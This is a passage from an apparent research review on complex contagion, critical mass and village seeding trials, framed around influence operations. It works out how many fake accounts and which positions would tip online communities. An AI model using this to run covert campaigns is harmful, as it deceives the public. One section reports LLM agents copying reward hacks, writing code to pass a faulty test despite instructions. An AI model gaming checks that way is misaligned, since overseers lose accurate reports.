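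Two friends can also lead to more adoption than one without any reinforcement, because they give a person two chances to adopt. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) looked for an effect beyond this in a country-wide promotion of a mobile data product. They randomly exposed people to one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon. All three of their analyses indicated that signals from two friends amplified each other, by an amount that depended on how embedded people were in the surrounding network.

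An operator with two accounts could aim them at two people or at one. If each approach succeeds 10% of the time, approaching two people wins 0.2 adopters on average, and approaching one person twice wins 0.19 if the chances are independent. Approaching one person twice therefore wins more people directly if the first approach makes the second even slightly more likely to succeed, and the increase needed is smaller at lower success rates. However, if the operator approaches two people, the message could spread from either of them.

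The experiment closest to an influence operation used harmless messages. For *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) ran 39 automated Twitter accounts with about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several of the accounts. In November and December 2014 the accounts introduced eight new hashtags to users around San Francisco. One encouraged flu vaccination, and another spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in town.

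The team fitted two models to the record of who retweeted. In the first, every exposure has the same independent chance of causing a retweet, whoever sent it. In the second, only the number of different accounts matters, and the chance of a retweet rises faster as that number nears a threshold. The second model fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The first model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after a lot.

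The researchers couldn't see which tweets a user had read, so they assumed that each tweet had a fixed chance of being seen and repeated the analysis for many values of that chance. Below 10%, the two models fit almost equally well. Users also chose how many of the accounts to follow, and people who follow several unfamiliar accounts may differ from those who follow one. The two models differ both in what they count and in whether there is a threshold, so the better fit could mean only that repeats from one account soon lose their effect. The study is decent evidence that five accounts are more effective than one account posting five times, and weaker evidence for a threshold. A retweet also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

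### Finding good positions

If reinforcement matters, counting someone's ties is a poor guide to their value as a seed. Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, proposed a measure they call complex centrality:

1. Start with a person and all of that person's contacts.
2. Trace the routes along which a behaviour could travel from this group to everyone else, using only bridges wide enough for the adoption threshold.
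3. For each other person, count the steps on the shortest such route. If there is no route, count zero.
4. Average these counts.

A higher average is better, which is odd for a measure of closeness. People the behaviour can't reach count as zero, so a high score means the behaviour can travel far and reach many people.

Guilbeault and Centola simulated thresholds from two to six on friendship networks from 74 American schools. They used each measure of centrality to pick one student, then seeded that student along with just enough friends to meet the threshold. Students picked for complex centrality set off larger cascades than those picked for having the most ties or for linking separate groups, and they often scored low on those other measures. Placement mattered most at these intermediate thresholds, since every method reached the whole school at a threshold of one and hardly anything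 spread above six.

They also looked at a microfinance programme that spread through 43 Indian villages. Villages with longer complex paths had higher adoption, with a correlation of 0.41, though the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.69. Neighbours of households with high complex centrality were also more likely to join. However, households were not randomly assigned to their positions, and the researchers had to estimate the thresholds. In simulations by Akbarpour and colleagues, which also used data on microfinance in Indian villages, randomly chosen households did nearly as well as central ones. Both teams had to assume a rule for how neighbours influence each other, and the value of placement depends heavily on that rule.

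Complex centrality also requires knowing who is connected to whom across the whole network. Ou and colleagues tested a method that needs less of this information, in which random people name friends and the best-connected of those friends become the seeds. It did better than seeding one popular person and that person's contacts, mainly in networks where a few people have far more ties than everyone else. They suggest it works because the seeds are both influential and widely scattered. Clustering the seeds therefore isn't always best, even for complex contagion.

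### What if one contact is sometimes enough?

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) objected in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that strict thresholds are unrealistic. In the studies they reviewed, each adopting friend after the first raised the adoption rate by less than a factor of five. Under a strict threshold of two, the second friend would raise it from 0 to 100%.

The cascades that failed on the clock can succeed if people have even a small chance of adopting after one contact. Suppose anyone with exactly one adopting contact has a 5% chance of adopting at each step. A lone seed has four contacts, so the chance that at least one of them adopts is 18.5% per step. On average, a second person adopts after about five steps, and the rest follow. The cascade that stopped at six people restarts sooner, because six holdouts each have a 5% chance of adopting per step.

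Eckles and colleagues proved a general version for large rings with a threshold of two. If all ties are short, the time to reach everyone grows in proportion to the number of people, *n*. If half of the ties are long and people adopt after one contact with probability *q*, it grows roughly as √*n*/*q*, so reaching a population a hundred times larger takes about ten times as long, not a hundred. The behaviour first spreads along short ties until it fills a long stretch of the ring, and then two long ties from that stretch happen to reach the same distant person, who adopts. In simulations with 1,000 people, the behaviour spread faster with long ties than with only short ones once *q* was above about 0.7%.

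They also simulated spread on real networks from Chinese, Indian and Ugandan villages and American colleges, with *q* at 5%. Replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones sped up the spread in every set of networks. Adding random ties also sped it up more than adding ties between people who already had friends in common.

This is a strong argument against the claim that clustered networks are better for spreading behaviour, but it is less informative about where to put seeds. The simulations on real networks all started from two adjacent seeds. The theorems are also about how long spread takes, and they assume that people who have adopted go on influencing others indefinitely, whereas most posts on social media lose their audience within days. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, published in *Organization Science*, reports similar findings and also stresses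 that the outcome depends on how long people stay engaged.

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2025) includes the advantages of both clustered and random ties in one model. Each contact with an adopter leads a person to adopt with a low probability *p*₁ until the person has met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability *p*₂ after that. Clustered ties bring more people up to that number, while random ties reach more people.

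Suppose everyone has six contacts, reinforcement starts with the third adopter, and *p*₂ is 80%. Three seeds next to one another on a ring reach 6 other people between them, two of whom hear from all three seeds. Three connected seeds in a random network reach 14 other people between them, each of whom hears from one seed.

| Chance after one contact (*p*₁) | New adopters after one step, ring | New adopters after one step, random network |
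|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The ring does better when a single contact rarely leads to adoption, and the random network does better when it often does. Wan and colleagues found that, over full cascades, clustered networks outperformed random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂, even with the other settings at their most favourable. Clustering helped less when people stayed influential for longer, had more contacts, or needed more adopters before reinforcement started.

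Clustering may help claims spread among AI agents. The language-model agents in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) adopted a claim whenever it was reinforced and never otherwise. On average, cascades reached 67% of the agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. But people in Centola's experiment did adopt after a single signal, so simulations that use such agents in place of people could overstate how much it helps to surround someone with several sources.

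Other recent simulations suggest that local reinforcement has limits. *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement* (2025) found that networks where a weak contagion starts easily tend to spread it more slowly and to fewer people. In *Beyond Individual Influence* (2026), the spread from seeds chosen to reinforce one another stalled in networks made up of tight, nearly separate communities, and distributing the seeds across communities worked better. *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) found that seeds in a network's well-connected core set off large cascades more often than seeds at its edge, which suggests that popular people can still be good seeds if their contacts also know one another.

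### Too many seeds too early

In the models of Kempe and colleagues, an extra seed never reduces the final number of adopters. Iyer and Adamic, in *When Can Overambitious Seeding Cost You?*, showed that it can if people try something once and then leave for good. They had in mind products that people use with their friends. Someone who joins before enough friends have joined has a bad experience, leaves, and isn't there when the friends arrive.

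One of their examples is a network with a core of 100 people who all know one another and a periphery of 100 people who each know one person in the core. Each day, anyone who has the product but hasn't tried it yet has a 10% chance of trying it. Those who find a friend using it that day use it every day from then on, and the rest never use it again. People in the core are almost certain to find at least one of their 99 friends there using it. But if the developer gives the product to all 200 people at once, about 47 people in the periphery will try it on a day when their only friend isn't using it, and quit. If the developer starts with the core and waits until everyone there uses it daily before giving it to the periphery, nobody quits.

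The same could happen to an operation that wants people to join a group, a boycott or a new platform. If it invites everybody on the first day, many will find few others taking part. The model matters less for a rumour or a single vote, which doesn't need people to stay involved. Iyer and Adamic also review research on other harms of overexposure, such as disappointed customers who warn their friends.

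### Several accounts around the same people

If people adopt a claim only after hearing it from several sources, an operator does better with a few accounts around each target than with one excellent account or thousands of scattered ones. How many accounts that takes depends on whether the adoption threshold is a number of contacts or a share of them. If someone needs to hear a claim from two people, two accounts are enough, however many friends disagree. If people need a quarter of their contacts to agree, counting the operator's accounts, the operator needs more accounts for people with more real contacts. When none of the real contacts agree, that means 4 accounts around someone with 10 real contacts and 34 around someone with 100.

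These numbers are based on the assumption that a fake account counts as much as a friend. Centola and Macy also tried giving long ties half the weight of close ones, so that two acquaintances counted as much as one friend. By that rule, someone who needs to hear from two friends would need to hear from four fake accounts.

Because one agent can run many accounts, the number of accounts matters here rather than the number of agents, and only up to a point. If signals after the third add as little as they seemed to in Centola's forum, a fifth account around one person is mostly wasted, and an operator with 1,000 accounts could instead put four in each of 250 friendship circles.

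The operator might need that many circles because a behaviour can get stuck inside one. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulated firms that copy digital tools from one another. When each firm watched 50 others and needed to see three succeed before adopting a tool, a cascade required clustered seeds amounting to 1–2% of all firms, and even then it started only 43% of the time. In a town of 100,000 people, the same share would be 1,000 to 2,000 seeds, all placed near one another.

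## How large a minority must be to change a group

An adoption threshold describes one person and their contacts. A whole group can also have a threshold, called critical mass, which is the share of members who must hold to a new norm before the rest switch. If a group has one, a campaign with too few accounts to reach it achieves almost nothing, but a few more accounts could win over nearly everyone.

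### Naming a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw a photograph of the same face. In each round the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but not who the partner was or how many people were playing. Every group soon settled on one name.

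Then a few participants controlled by the researchers all began typing the same new name and never stopped. In each of five pairs of groups, this committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. Where it was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the end. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them were, and at 31% everybody was. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

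### Why about a quarter

Centola and colleagues had predicted the figure from a simple model:

1. Two people meet at random. One speaks and the other listens.
2. The speaker uses the name they have heard most often in their last *M* conversations as a listener.
3. The listener remembers the name and forgets the oldest one in memory.
4. Committed people always use the new name.

The critical mass can be worked out by hand. This calculation assumes that each person remembers their last 12 conversations, which is about the memory length that fitted the players. If the committed minority is 20% of the group, everyone hears the new name 20% of the time at first. The chance that it is then the more common name in someone's last 12 conversations is about 1.2%, counting half of the six-six ties. Those few people start using it, so others hear it slightly more often, but the spread stalls when people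 hear the new name about 21% of the time.

If the minority is 25%, the first wave converts 3.4% of the others. The new name now makes up 27.6% of what people hear, which raises the converted share to 5.4%, and this time the growth doesn't stop. The growth continues only if the minority is larger than 24.2%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, got the same figure from simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 people.

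A longer memory raises the critical mass because it averages out lucky streaks. Someone who hears the new name a quarter of the time will find it dominating their last four conversations 16% of the time, but their last 12 only 3.4% of the time. In the simulations, the critical mass was just over 10% with a memory of four and 40% with a memory of 100. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, a 2024 modelling study, puts it at about 31% with a memory of 25.

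Incentives change the size of the minority needed at least as much. If people value matching on the new name twice as much as matching on the old one, a minority of under 10% is enough. If they value the old name twice as much, the same hand calculation gives about 42%.

Centola and colleagues didn't expect 25% to be universal, and other models produce very different thresholds. In an earlier model, speakers pick at random from the names they remember instead of choosing the most common, and 10% is enough. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that the critical mass can be very small if people are reluctant to change their views. A long memory has roughly the opposite effect in Centola's model. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reviews estimates from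 real social movements and workplaces that range from 3.5% to 40%.

### Language models playing the same game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with AI agents in place of people. The agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two letters as a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each remembered only its last few meetings. Without outside pressure, populations tended to prefer one letter, even when a single agent, asked once, showed no preference. The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other.

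| Model | Population | Agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter on their own. One agent in 24 is about 4% of the population, so small differences in the table mean little. Llama 3 also had a shorter memory than the others, which could explain some of its low numbers, and all four models are old. But the range from 2% to 67% is far too wide to come from rounding, and the agents played by almost the same rules.

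The critical mass also depends on which norm the minority is trying to replace. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured it for every pair in sets of eight names. In a population of DeepSeek agents, 3% could move the group from one name to another, but moving it back took 63%. Sometimes a small minority could succeed in two steps, by first moving the group to a third name that was easier to get it to adopt, but fewer than 10% of such detours reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

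Flint and colleagues also found that the minority share needed to change a group varied with population size in small populations but was constant in large ones. So in large populations, the number of agents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the population.

### Fewer agents in better places

In the experiments above, anyone could meet anyone. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026) instead put 10,000 simulated agents on networks, with behaviour copied from four language models. In the network with the most uneven connections, about half of the agents had four or five connections and a few had up to 100. The median critical mass there was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least connected.

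Good placement reduced the number of committed agents needed, but they seem to have needed about the same share of the conversation wherever they were. Every tie in the simulation was equally likely to host the next conversation, so an agent with 50 ties took part in ten times as many conversations as one with five. Based on the numbers of ties that Passaro and colleagues report, the best-connected 3% filled about a sixth of all places in conversations, as did a random 16% and the least-connected 35%.

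This is a rough calculation from medians, and individual cases varied widely. In 27 cases, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed. The simulation also placed the committed agents in positions that already had many ties. An operator would have to build up such positions or take them over from someone else.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Some behaviours spread among AI agents with no sign of a critical mass. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat every round, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Each agent saw what its six neighbours had submitted in the previous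 round.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

One agent in 256 is 0.4%, far less than the share usually needed to overturn a name. But the planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating, because only six agents could see its work, and an 11% cheating rate in a network with 191 free agents is about 21 agents. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when there was nothing to see. Cheating probably began in many places at once and then spread from each.

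A cheat that passes the test is useful to an agent even if nobody else copies it, whereas a new name is useless until others use it. Copying a cheat is therefore closer to spreading news than to adopting a convention. Copying also depended heavily on the model. All the agents in the networks ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In Vaid's tests, planting a single record of an accepted cheat raised that model's cheating from 44% to 96%, while Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. Warnings from the honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, and none of the agents cheated on a second problem.

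The 44% describes contagion among AI agents, not the rate at which people pick up opinions. Such contagion could matter to an influence operation in settings where AI agents read and copy one another's work, because one planted example might change what other people's agents do.

### People and agents in one group

There is less evidence on groups that contain both people and AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds, then measured how similar the descriptions were at the end. The agents were not instructed to promote anything.

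When agents made up 12.5% of a group describing shapes, people and agents agreed 8% more than all-human groups did, mostly using the people's descriptions. With 33% agents, agreement fell by 23%, and with 50% it fell by 15%. Agreement recovered at 75%, but the shared descriptions came from the agents. All-human groups tended to say what a shape reminded them of, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

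Here, a share well above 25% left the group less able to agree instead of converting it. When the researchers told the agents in the 33% group to stick more firmly to their own descriptions, agreement fell further, by about 10%. That might be enough for an operator who only wants to stop a group from agreeing. The evidence is thin, though, because the reported statistics are consistent with a single group of 24 for each share of agents.

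### Can a few percent of bots silence a majority?

People discussing bots often cite a much smaller figure. In a simulated social network, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019, *Are social bots a real threat?*) found that bots making up as little as 2–4% of participants tipped the climate of opinion in two out of three cases.

The simulation is based on the spiral of silence, a theory that people speak up when they sense that their opinion is in the majority and go quiet when they sense that it isn't, because they fear isolation. Nobody in the theory changes their mind, so the bots win when the other side stops talking. That may matter a great deal in an online argument but wouldn't necessarily change the result of a secret ballot.

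The 2–4% figure also applies to a highly polarised setting, and depends on how dense the network is and where the bots are placed in it. If the two sides start level, each should win about half the time without bots, so the bots raise their side's chances from about half to two in three. That is a smaller effect than "2% of accounts can silence a majority" suggests.

In *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021) gave simulated people the same rules but divided the network into communities. A minority opinion was more likely to survive somewhere when there were many small communities with few ties between them. They also note that, in studies of real people, what users see online only slightly affects their sense of the general opinion.

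Another simulation, in Keijzer and Mäs's *The strength of weak bots*, starts from the finding that bots have very limited contact with human users and shows that bots may still spread falsehoods. These models show that a small number of bots could matter if people follow certain rules, but they don't test whether people do.

### Do political opinions behave like names?

The naming experiment is strong evidence about naming, but its result may not apply to other kinds of group change. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, had held their convention for only a few minutes, and lost money every time they failed to match a partner. A player would lose little by going along if a quarter of their partners suddenly started saying "Mary".

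Unlike the experiment's participants, who earned 10 cents for agreeing with a stranger, voters usually have opinions that are years old and shared with friends and family, and some would feel ashamed to switch. In the model, these attachments work like a preference for the old convention or a very long memory, both of which raise the critical mass. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can add resistance that their design left out. They expected the required minority to be only marginally larger when people lean towards the established behaviour, but the 42% required with a twofold preference is more than a marginal increase, and some political attachments are probably stronger than that.

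The software chose whom players in the experiment met, and players couldn't tell whether they had met a partner before. Members of an online group can see account names, ignore newcomers, ask a moderator to remove them, check with someone they know, or leave. Most also have many other sources of political information, so accounts that make up a quarter of one group supply a much smaller share of what its members hear about politics.

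Some of the things an influence operation might want to change do resemble naming conventions, however. Members of a forum need to agree on which words to use, how rude people can be, which sources count as respectable and what you can say without being shouted down. These norms are mostly about matching others, and few people have strong feelings about them. Centola and colleagues suggested looking for the influence of committed minorities in civility on discussion forums and in the Chinese government's practice of paying people to post anonymously in online communities. Changing what people say in a group is a more plausible goal for a committed minority than changing how they vote, although the first might eventually help with the second.

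### From a share to a number of accounts

Suppose that an operator adds fake accounts to a community of real members, and that everyone speaks equally often. To make up a share *p* of the enlarged community, the operator needs

accounts = real members × *p* / (1 − *p*).

To make up 25% of a group, a campaign needs to add one account for every three real members. In a group of 200, it needs to add 67 accounts, which is just over a quarter of the new total of 267.

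| Critical mass | 20 real members | 200 real members | 10,000 real members | 10 million real members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 7 | 310 | 309,000 |
| 10% | 3 | 23 | 1,112 | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 7 | 67 | 3,334 | 3.3 million |
| 42% | 15 | 145 | 7,242 | 7.2 million |

Making up 25% of a community with 10 million real people would take about 3.3 million accounts, which would look very strange on any platform. The largest state-backed Twitter campaign that Di Marco and colleagues examined had 2,148 accounts, enough to make up 25% of a community with about 6,400 real people.

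Real supporters reduce the number of fake accounts needed. If 40 of the 200 members already hold the operator's view and won't give it up, 14 fake accounts bring the committed share to 25%. Silent members may also reduce the number. If 20 people write nearly everything in the group, seven fake accounts that each write as much as they do make up about a quarter of the active voices. This fits the calculation from Passaro's networks, where the share of the conversation seemed to matter more than the share of the population. The fake accounts would still have to get other members to listen to them, which the naming game guaranteed by pairing everybody.

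With a critical mass of 25%, each account can win over at most three people, however large the community is. In the invented campaign described earlier, 1,000 accounts changed 50 people. If the convention experiments carried over perfectly, the same number of accounts could change one community of up to 3,000 people or 14 separate groups of 200. That is a large assumption, but the calculation shows why adding accounts could be worthwhile in a small group.

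Accounts that could form a critical mass in a small group are too few to do so in a large one. Among 10 million people, 1,000 accounts are 0.01% of the population and 2,000 are 0.02%. Under any model with a threshold near 25%, neither number would change the convention. In a residents' association or a moderators' chat, by contrast, going from 50 accounts to 67 might be enough to change it.

An operator who wants to influence a whole country therefore has two options. One is to target communities small enough to tip and hope the change spreads from them, but that spread is a complex contagion, with the difficulties that brings. The other is to give up on critical mass and put the message where many people will hear it. In that case, one good position may matter more than a thousand extra accounts.

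## Seeding trials in Honduras, Malawi and India

Whether an operator should put effort into securing good positions depends on how people in real communities respond, which models can't settle. Field researchers have tested this in villages. They introduce something new, such as a vitamin or a farming method, through a few residents, called seeds, and count how many other people adopt it. Villages are randomly assigned different methods of choosing seeds, which almost no study of a real influence operation can do. The trials also changed what people did, but they are an indirect guide to influence operations because everything they promoted was meant to help the villagers.

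### Vitamins and chlorine

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared ways of choosing seeds in 32 villages in rural Honduras with 5,773 participants. They promoted two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying drinking water. For each product, they seeded a random 5% of people in nine villages. In another nine, they seeded the 5% whom other villagers had named most often as contacts. In nine more, they used friendship nomination, seeding one friend of each person in a random 5%. The other five villages didn't get the product.

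Each seed received the product, some instruction and four tickets to give to people outside the household. Anyone with a ticket could pay a small fee to redeem it at a local shop for the same product and four more tickets to pass on. The second round was the last, so one seed could lead to at most 4 + 16 = 20 redemptions.

| Seeds | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
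| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Friends of random villagers | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Friendship nomination raised multivitamin redemptions by 12% over random seeding (confidence interval 7% to 18%), but made no difference for chlorine. Seeding the most-named villagers did no better than random seeding for either product, although other people had named them 2.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues suspect that popular villagers mostly know one another, so their tickets circulated within the same group.

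The researchers attribute the difference between the products to how much effort each took to use. Villagers already thought well of vitamins, which are easy to take and were hard to get. Villagers mostly used chlorine for washing clothes, and purifying water with it takes several unfamiliar steps, so people may have needed encouragement from more than one neighbour. That fits the theory of complex contagion, but the researchers compared only two products, which differed in many other ways.

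The confidence interval is also too narrow. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018) objected in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* that the analysis assumed outcomes within a village were independent. They can't be, because people get second-round tickets only after a neighbour redeems a first-round one. The 2,700 multivitamin tickets in the two groups came from 18 villages, and one shopkeeper or priest who promoted or opposed the vitamins could have affected whether hundreds were redeemed.

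In 150 Chinese villages that Chin and colleagues analysed, the share of households buying crop insurance had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between villages. If redemption in Honduras varied that much, the difference between two groups of nine villages would have a standard error of about 9 points, and the observed difference was 8. The Honduras trial grouped similar villages before they were assigned at random, which should have reduced the noise. In models that accounted for village characteristics, nomination raised the rate at which people redeemed first-round tickets by 65%, with an interval from 10% to 147%, but had no detectable effect on the second round. So the friends of random villagers may well be better at reaching their own contacts, but there is little sign here that the advantage spread further.

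### 176 villages and eight fractions

The next trial, reported in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024), was much larger, with 24,702 people in 176 villages in another part of western Honduras. The team seeded 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100% of the households in each village, choosing them at random in half of the villages and by friendship nomination in the other half. They had planned this comparison in advance in a published protocol, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017).

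Health workers visited each seed household monthly for 22 months to counsel people on pregnancy, birth and the care of small children. Afterwards a separate team surveyed people in all the households without knowing which had been visited. Airoldi and Christakis measured 117 outcomes, including whether people knew the danger signs in pregnancy, whether they thought fathers should come to prenatal appointments, and what they did when a child had diarrhoea.

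For each outcome, the researchers estimated the smallest share of households that health workers had to visit for the whole village to do about as well as villages where they visited every household. They made separate estimates for households chosen at random and households chosen by nomination. For the belief that fathers should come to prenatal appointments, the share was 39% with random choice and 32% with nomination. The average village had 57 participating households, so nomination meant visiting about four fewer.

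| Outcomes | Better with nomination | Households saved | Better with nomination, counting visits delivered | Households saved, counting visits delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 34 | 7.4 points | 93 | 2.9 points |
| 33 that visits clearly changed in visited homes | 12 | 12.3 points | 27 | 5.0 points |
| 68 on knowledge | 20 | 7.7 points | 54 | 3.1 points |
| 44 on practices | 13 | 7.0 points | 34 | 2.6 points |

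The two right-hand columns count a household as seeded only if it received at least 15 of the 22 visits. In a village of 57 households, the savings in the table range from one or two households to seven.

Even these numbers probably overstate the benefit of nomination, because they appear to be averages over only the outcomes on which it did better. For people in households that nobody visited, Airoldi and Christakis reported that nomination saved an average of 3.3 points on the 87 outcomes where it did better, but 1.5 points, or less than one household per village, over all 113 outcomes they could compare. If each outcome counted equally, random choice must have done better by an average of about 4.5 points on the other 26.

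The savings were larger with few seeds, mostly at 5% and 10% of households. That makes sense, since the two methods choose mostly the same homes at 75% and exactly the same ones at 100%.

For the belief that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, visiting 32% of households gave the same result as visiting all of them, however the researchers chose the households. But 98.7% of people in the fully visited villages held that belief, so there may have been little left to change. More generally, "about as well" meant that the researchers couldn't detect a difference. Each combination of method and fraction had only 11 villages, and the noisier the data, the smaller the fraction at which a real difference becomes undetectable. For 84 of the 117 outcomes, the visits had no clear effect even on the families who received them, so matching the fully visited villages on one of those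 outcomes is easy and is not evidence of spread.

For the 33 outcomes that visits did change, visiting more households kept producing more change across the village. The number of households mattered more for practices than for knowledge, roughly as expected if knowledge spreads by simple contagion and practices by complex contagion. It is less clear whether extra households help more with easy changes or with hard ones. Airoldi and Christakis write in the text that it is the easy ones, but they write the opposite in the caption to the graph of the same data.

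Nomination, on the other hand, tended to help most with outcomes that were easier to change. The correlation was weak across all outcomes (0.20) and stronger among practices (0.44). Nominated seeds had more ties than random ones and were closer to one another, which should help with behaviours that need reinforcement. But the extra ties seem to explain the results better, since someone with more friends can tell more people, which is most useful when telling people is enough.

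Of the 44 practices, 11 had a detectable effect on the immediate neighbours of visited households and 10 had one on households further away. So a practice could reach the friends of a seed's friends, but the researchers detected no spread for about three-quarters of the practices.

The trial also indicates how hard people are to change. In villages with no visits, 29.5% of people knew that babies should have only breast milk for six months, compared with 50.7% where health workers had visited every home. For the use of zinc to treat diarrhoea, the gap was only 7 percentage points. An influence operation can hardly expect a few messages to achieve more than 22 home visits by trained health workers did, at least on matters where people already have habits.

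This is the most useful of the village trials for comparing numbers with placement, because it varied both. Going from 5% to 30% of households meant adding about 14 homes in an average village. Choosing homes by nomination had the same effect as adding somewhere between one and seven homes. Placement helped about as much as a few extra seeds would have, which is close to what one would expect from Akbarpour and colleagues' theorem on random seeds. But nomination is only a rough way of finding good positions, and the trial didn't test the best possible ones.

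In both Honduran trials, researchers chose seeds from a map of each village's social ties made before the programme began. Such maps can go out of date, partly because of the programme itself. Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025) report in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* that an educational programme changed who interacted with whom.

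### Two farmers per village in Malawi

In Malawi, economists used adoption thresholds to decide whom to seed. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* describes how Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues worked with the agriculture ministry to introduce pit planting in 200 villages. In this method, farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water, instead of on ridges. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers used it beforehand. It raised yields by about 44% among the farmers the ministry trained.

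Each village got exactly two seeds, and the researchers assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing them:

- In the comparison villages, the ministry's field agents picked two farmers as they normally would.
- In "complex" villages, a simulation picked the pair that would spread the method furthest if most farmers needed to know two informed people. Both were usually very well connected.
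- In "simple" villages, the simulation assumed that one informed contact was enough. It usually picked one well-connected farmer and one near the edge of the network.
- In "geographic" villages, the simulation again assumed that farmers needed two contacts, but it used the distance between homes in place of a map of friendships.

The researchers then surveyed a sample of about 24 other farmers in each village. The results below adjust for differences between villages, and the third-year figures cover 141 villages.

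| How seeds were picked | Any other farmer adopted, year 2 | Any other farmer adopted, year 3 | Share of farmers adopting, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field agents | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |
| Complex | 67% | 85% | 11% |
| Simple | 58% | 73% | 8% |
| Geographic | 53% | 73% | 9% |

The clearest difference was in how often the method failed to spread. After three years, the surveyors found no new adopter in almost half of the villages where field agents had picked the seeds, compared with 15% of those with two central seeds. The difference in the share of farmers adopting was much smaller, and by the third year it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also could not rule out that the complex and simple methods worked equally well. The trial therefore gives good evidence that two central farmers were better than the agents' choices at getting the method started, but only suggestive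 evidence that thresholds of two were the reason.

Beaman and colleagues looked for the reason in two other ways. First, they compared the results with their simulations. If one contact were enough, about 85% of the villages where agents picked the seeds should have had some adoption by the second year. If most farmers needed two, fewer than half should have. The actual figure was 42%, which fits the second case. But many villages could also have had no adopters if the method only rarely spread from person to person. The researchers argue that farmers discussed pit planting often enough to make this unlikely, but they accept that complex contagion is hard to distinguish from other reasons why central seeds might do better.

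Second, they used the lottery to compare similar farmers. They knew which farmers each simulation would have picked in every village, whether or not the ministry trained them. They could therefore take two farmers who each had two such friends and compare the one whose friends were trained with the one whose friends weren't. In the first year, 5.7% of farmers with no close link to a trained seed knew how to plant in pits. Knowing one trained farmer added about 2 percentage points, and knowing two added 6. In the second year, one contact raised adoption by about 1 point and two raised it by 4, but a gap that size could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.16).

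No village in the trial had randomly chosen seeds or more than two seeds. The field agents picked fairly popular farmers, with about 13 and 10 contacts, against 17 and 13 for the central pairs. The trial therefore doesn't show whether four random farmers would have matched two central ones, which is the comparison in the theorem on random seeds. It shows that field agents' judgement about who is influential can be a poor substitute for mapping the network.

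Mapping each village's social network required surveying more than 80% of its households. In simulations, Beaman and colleagues needed about seven interviews to get 84–90% of the gains from targeting. They simulated asking random farmers whom they talk to about farming, then picking well-connected people from the answers.

### Asking who spreads news

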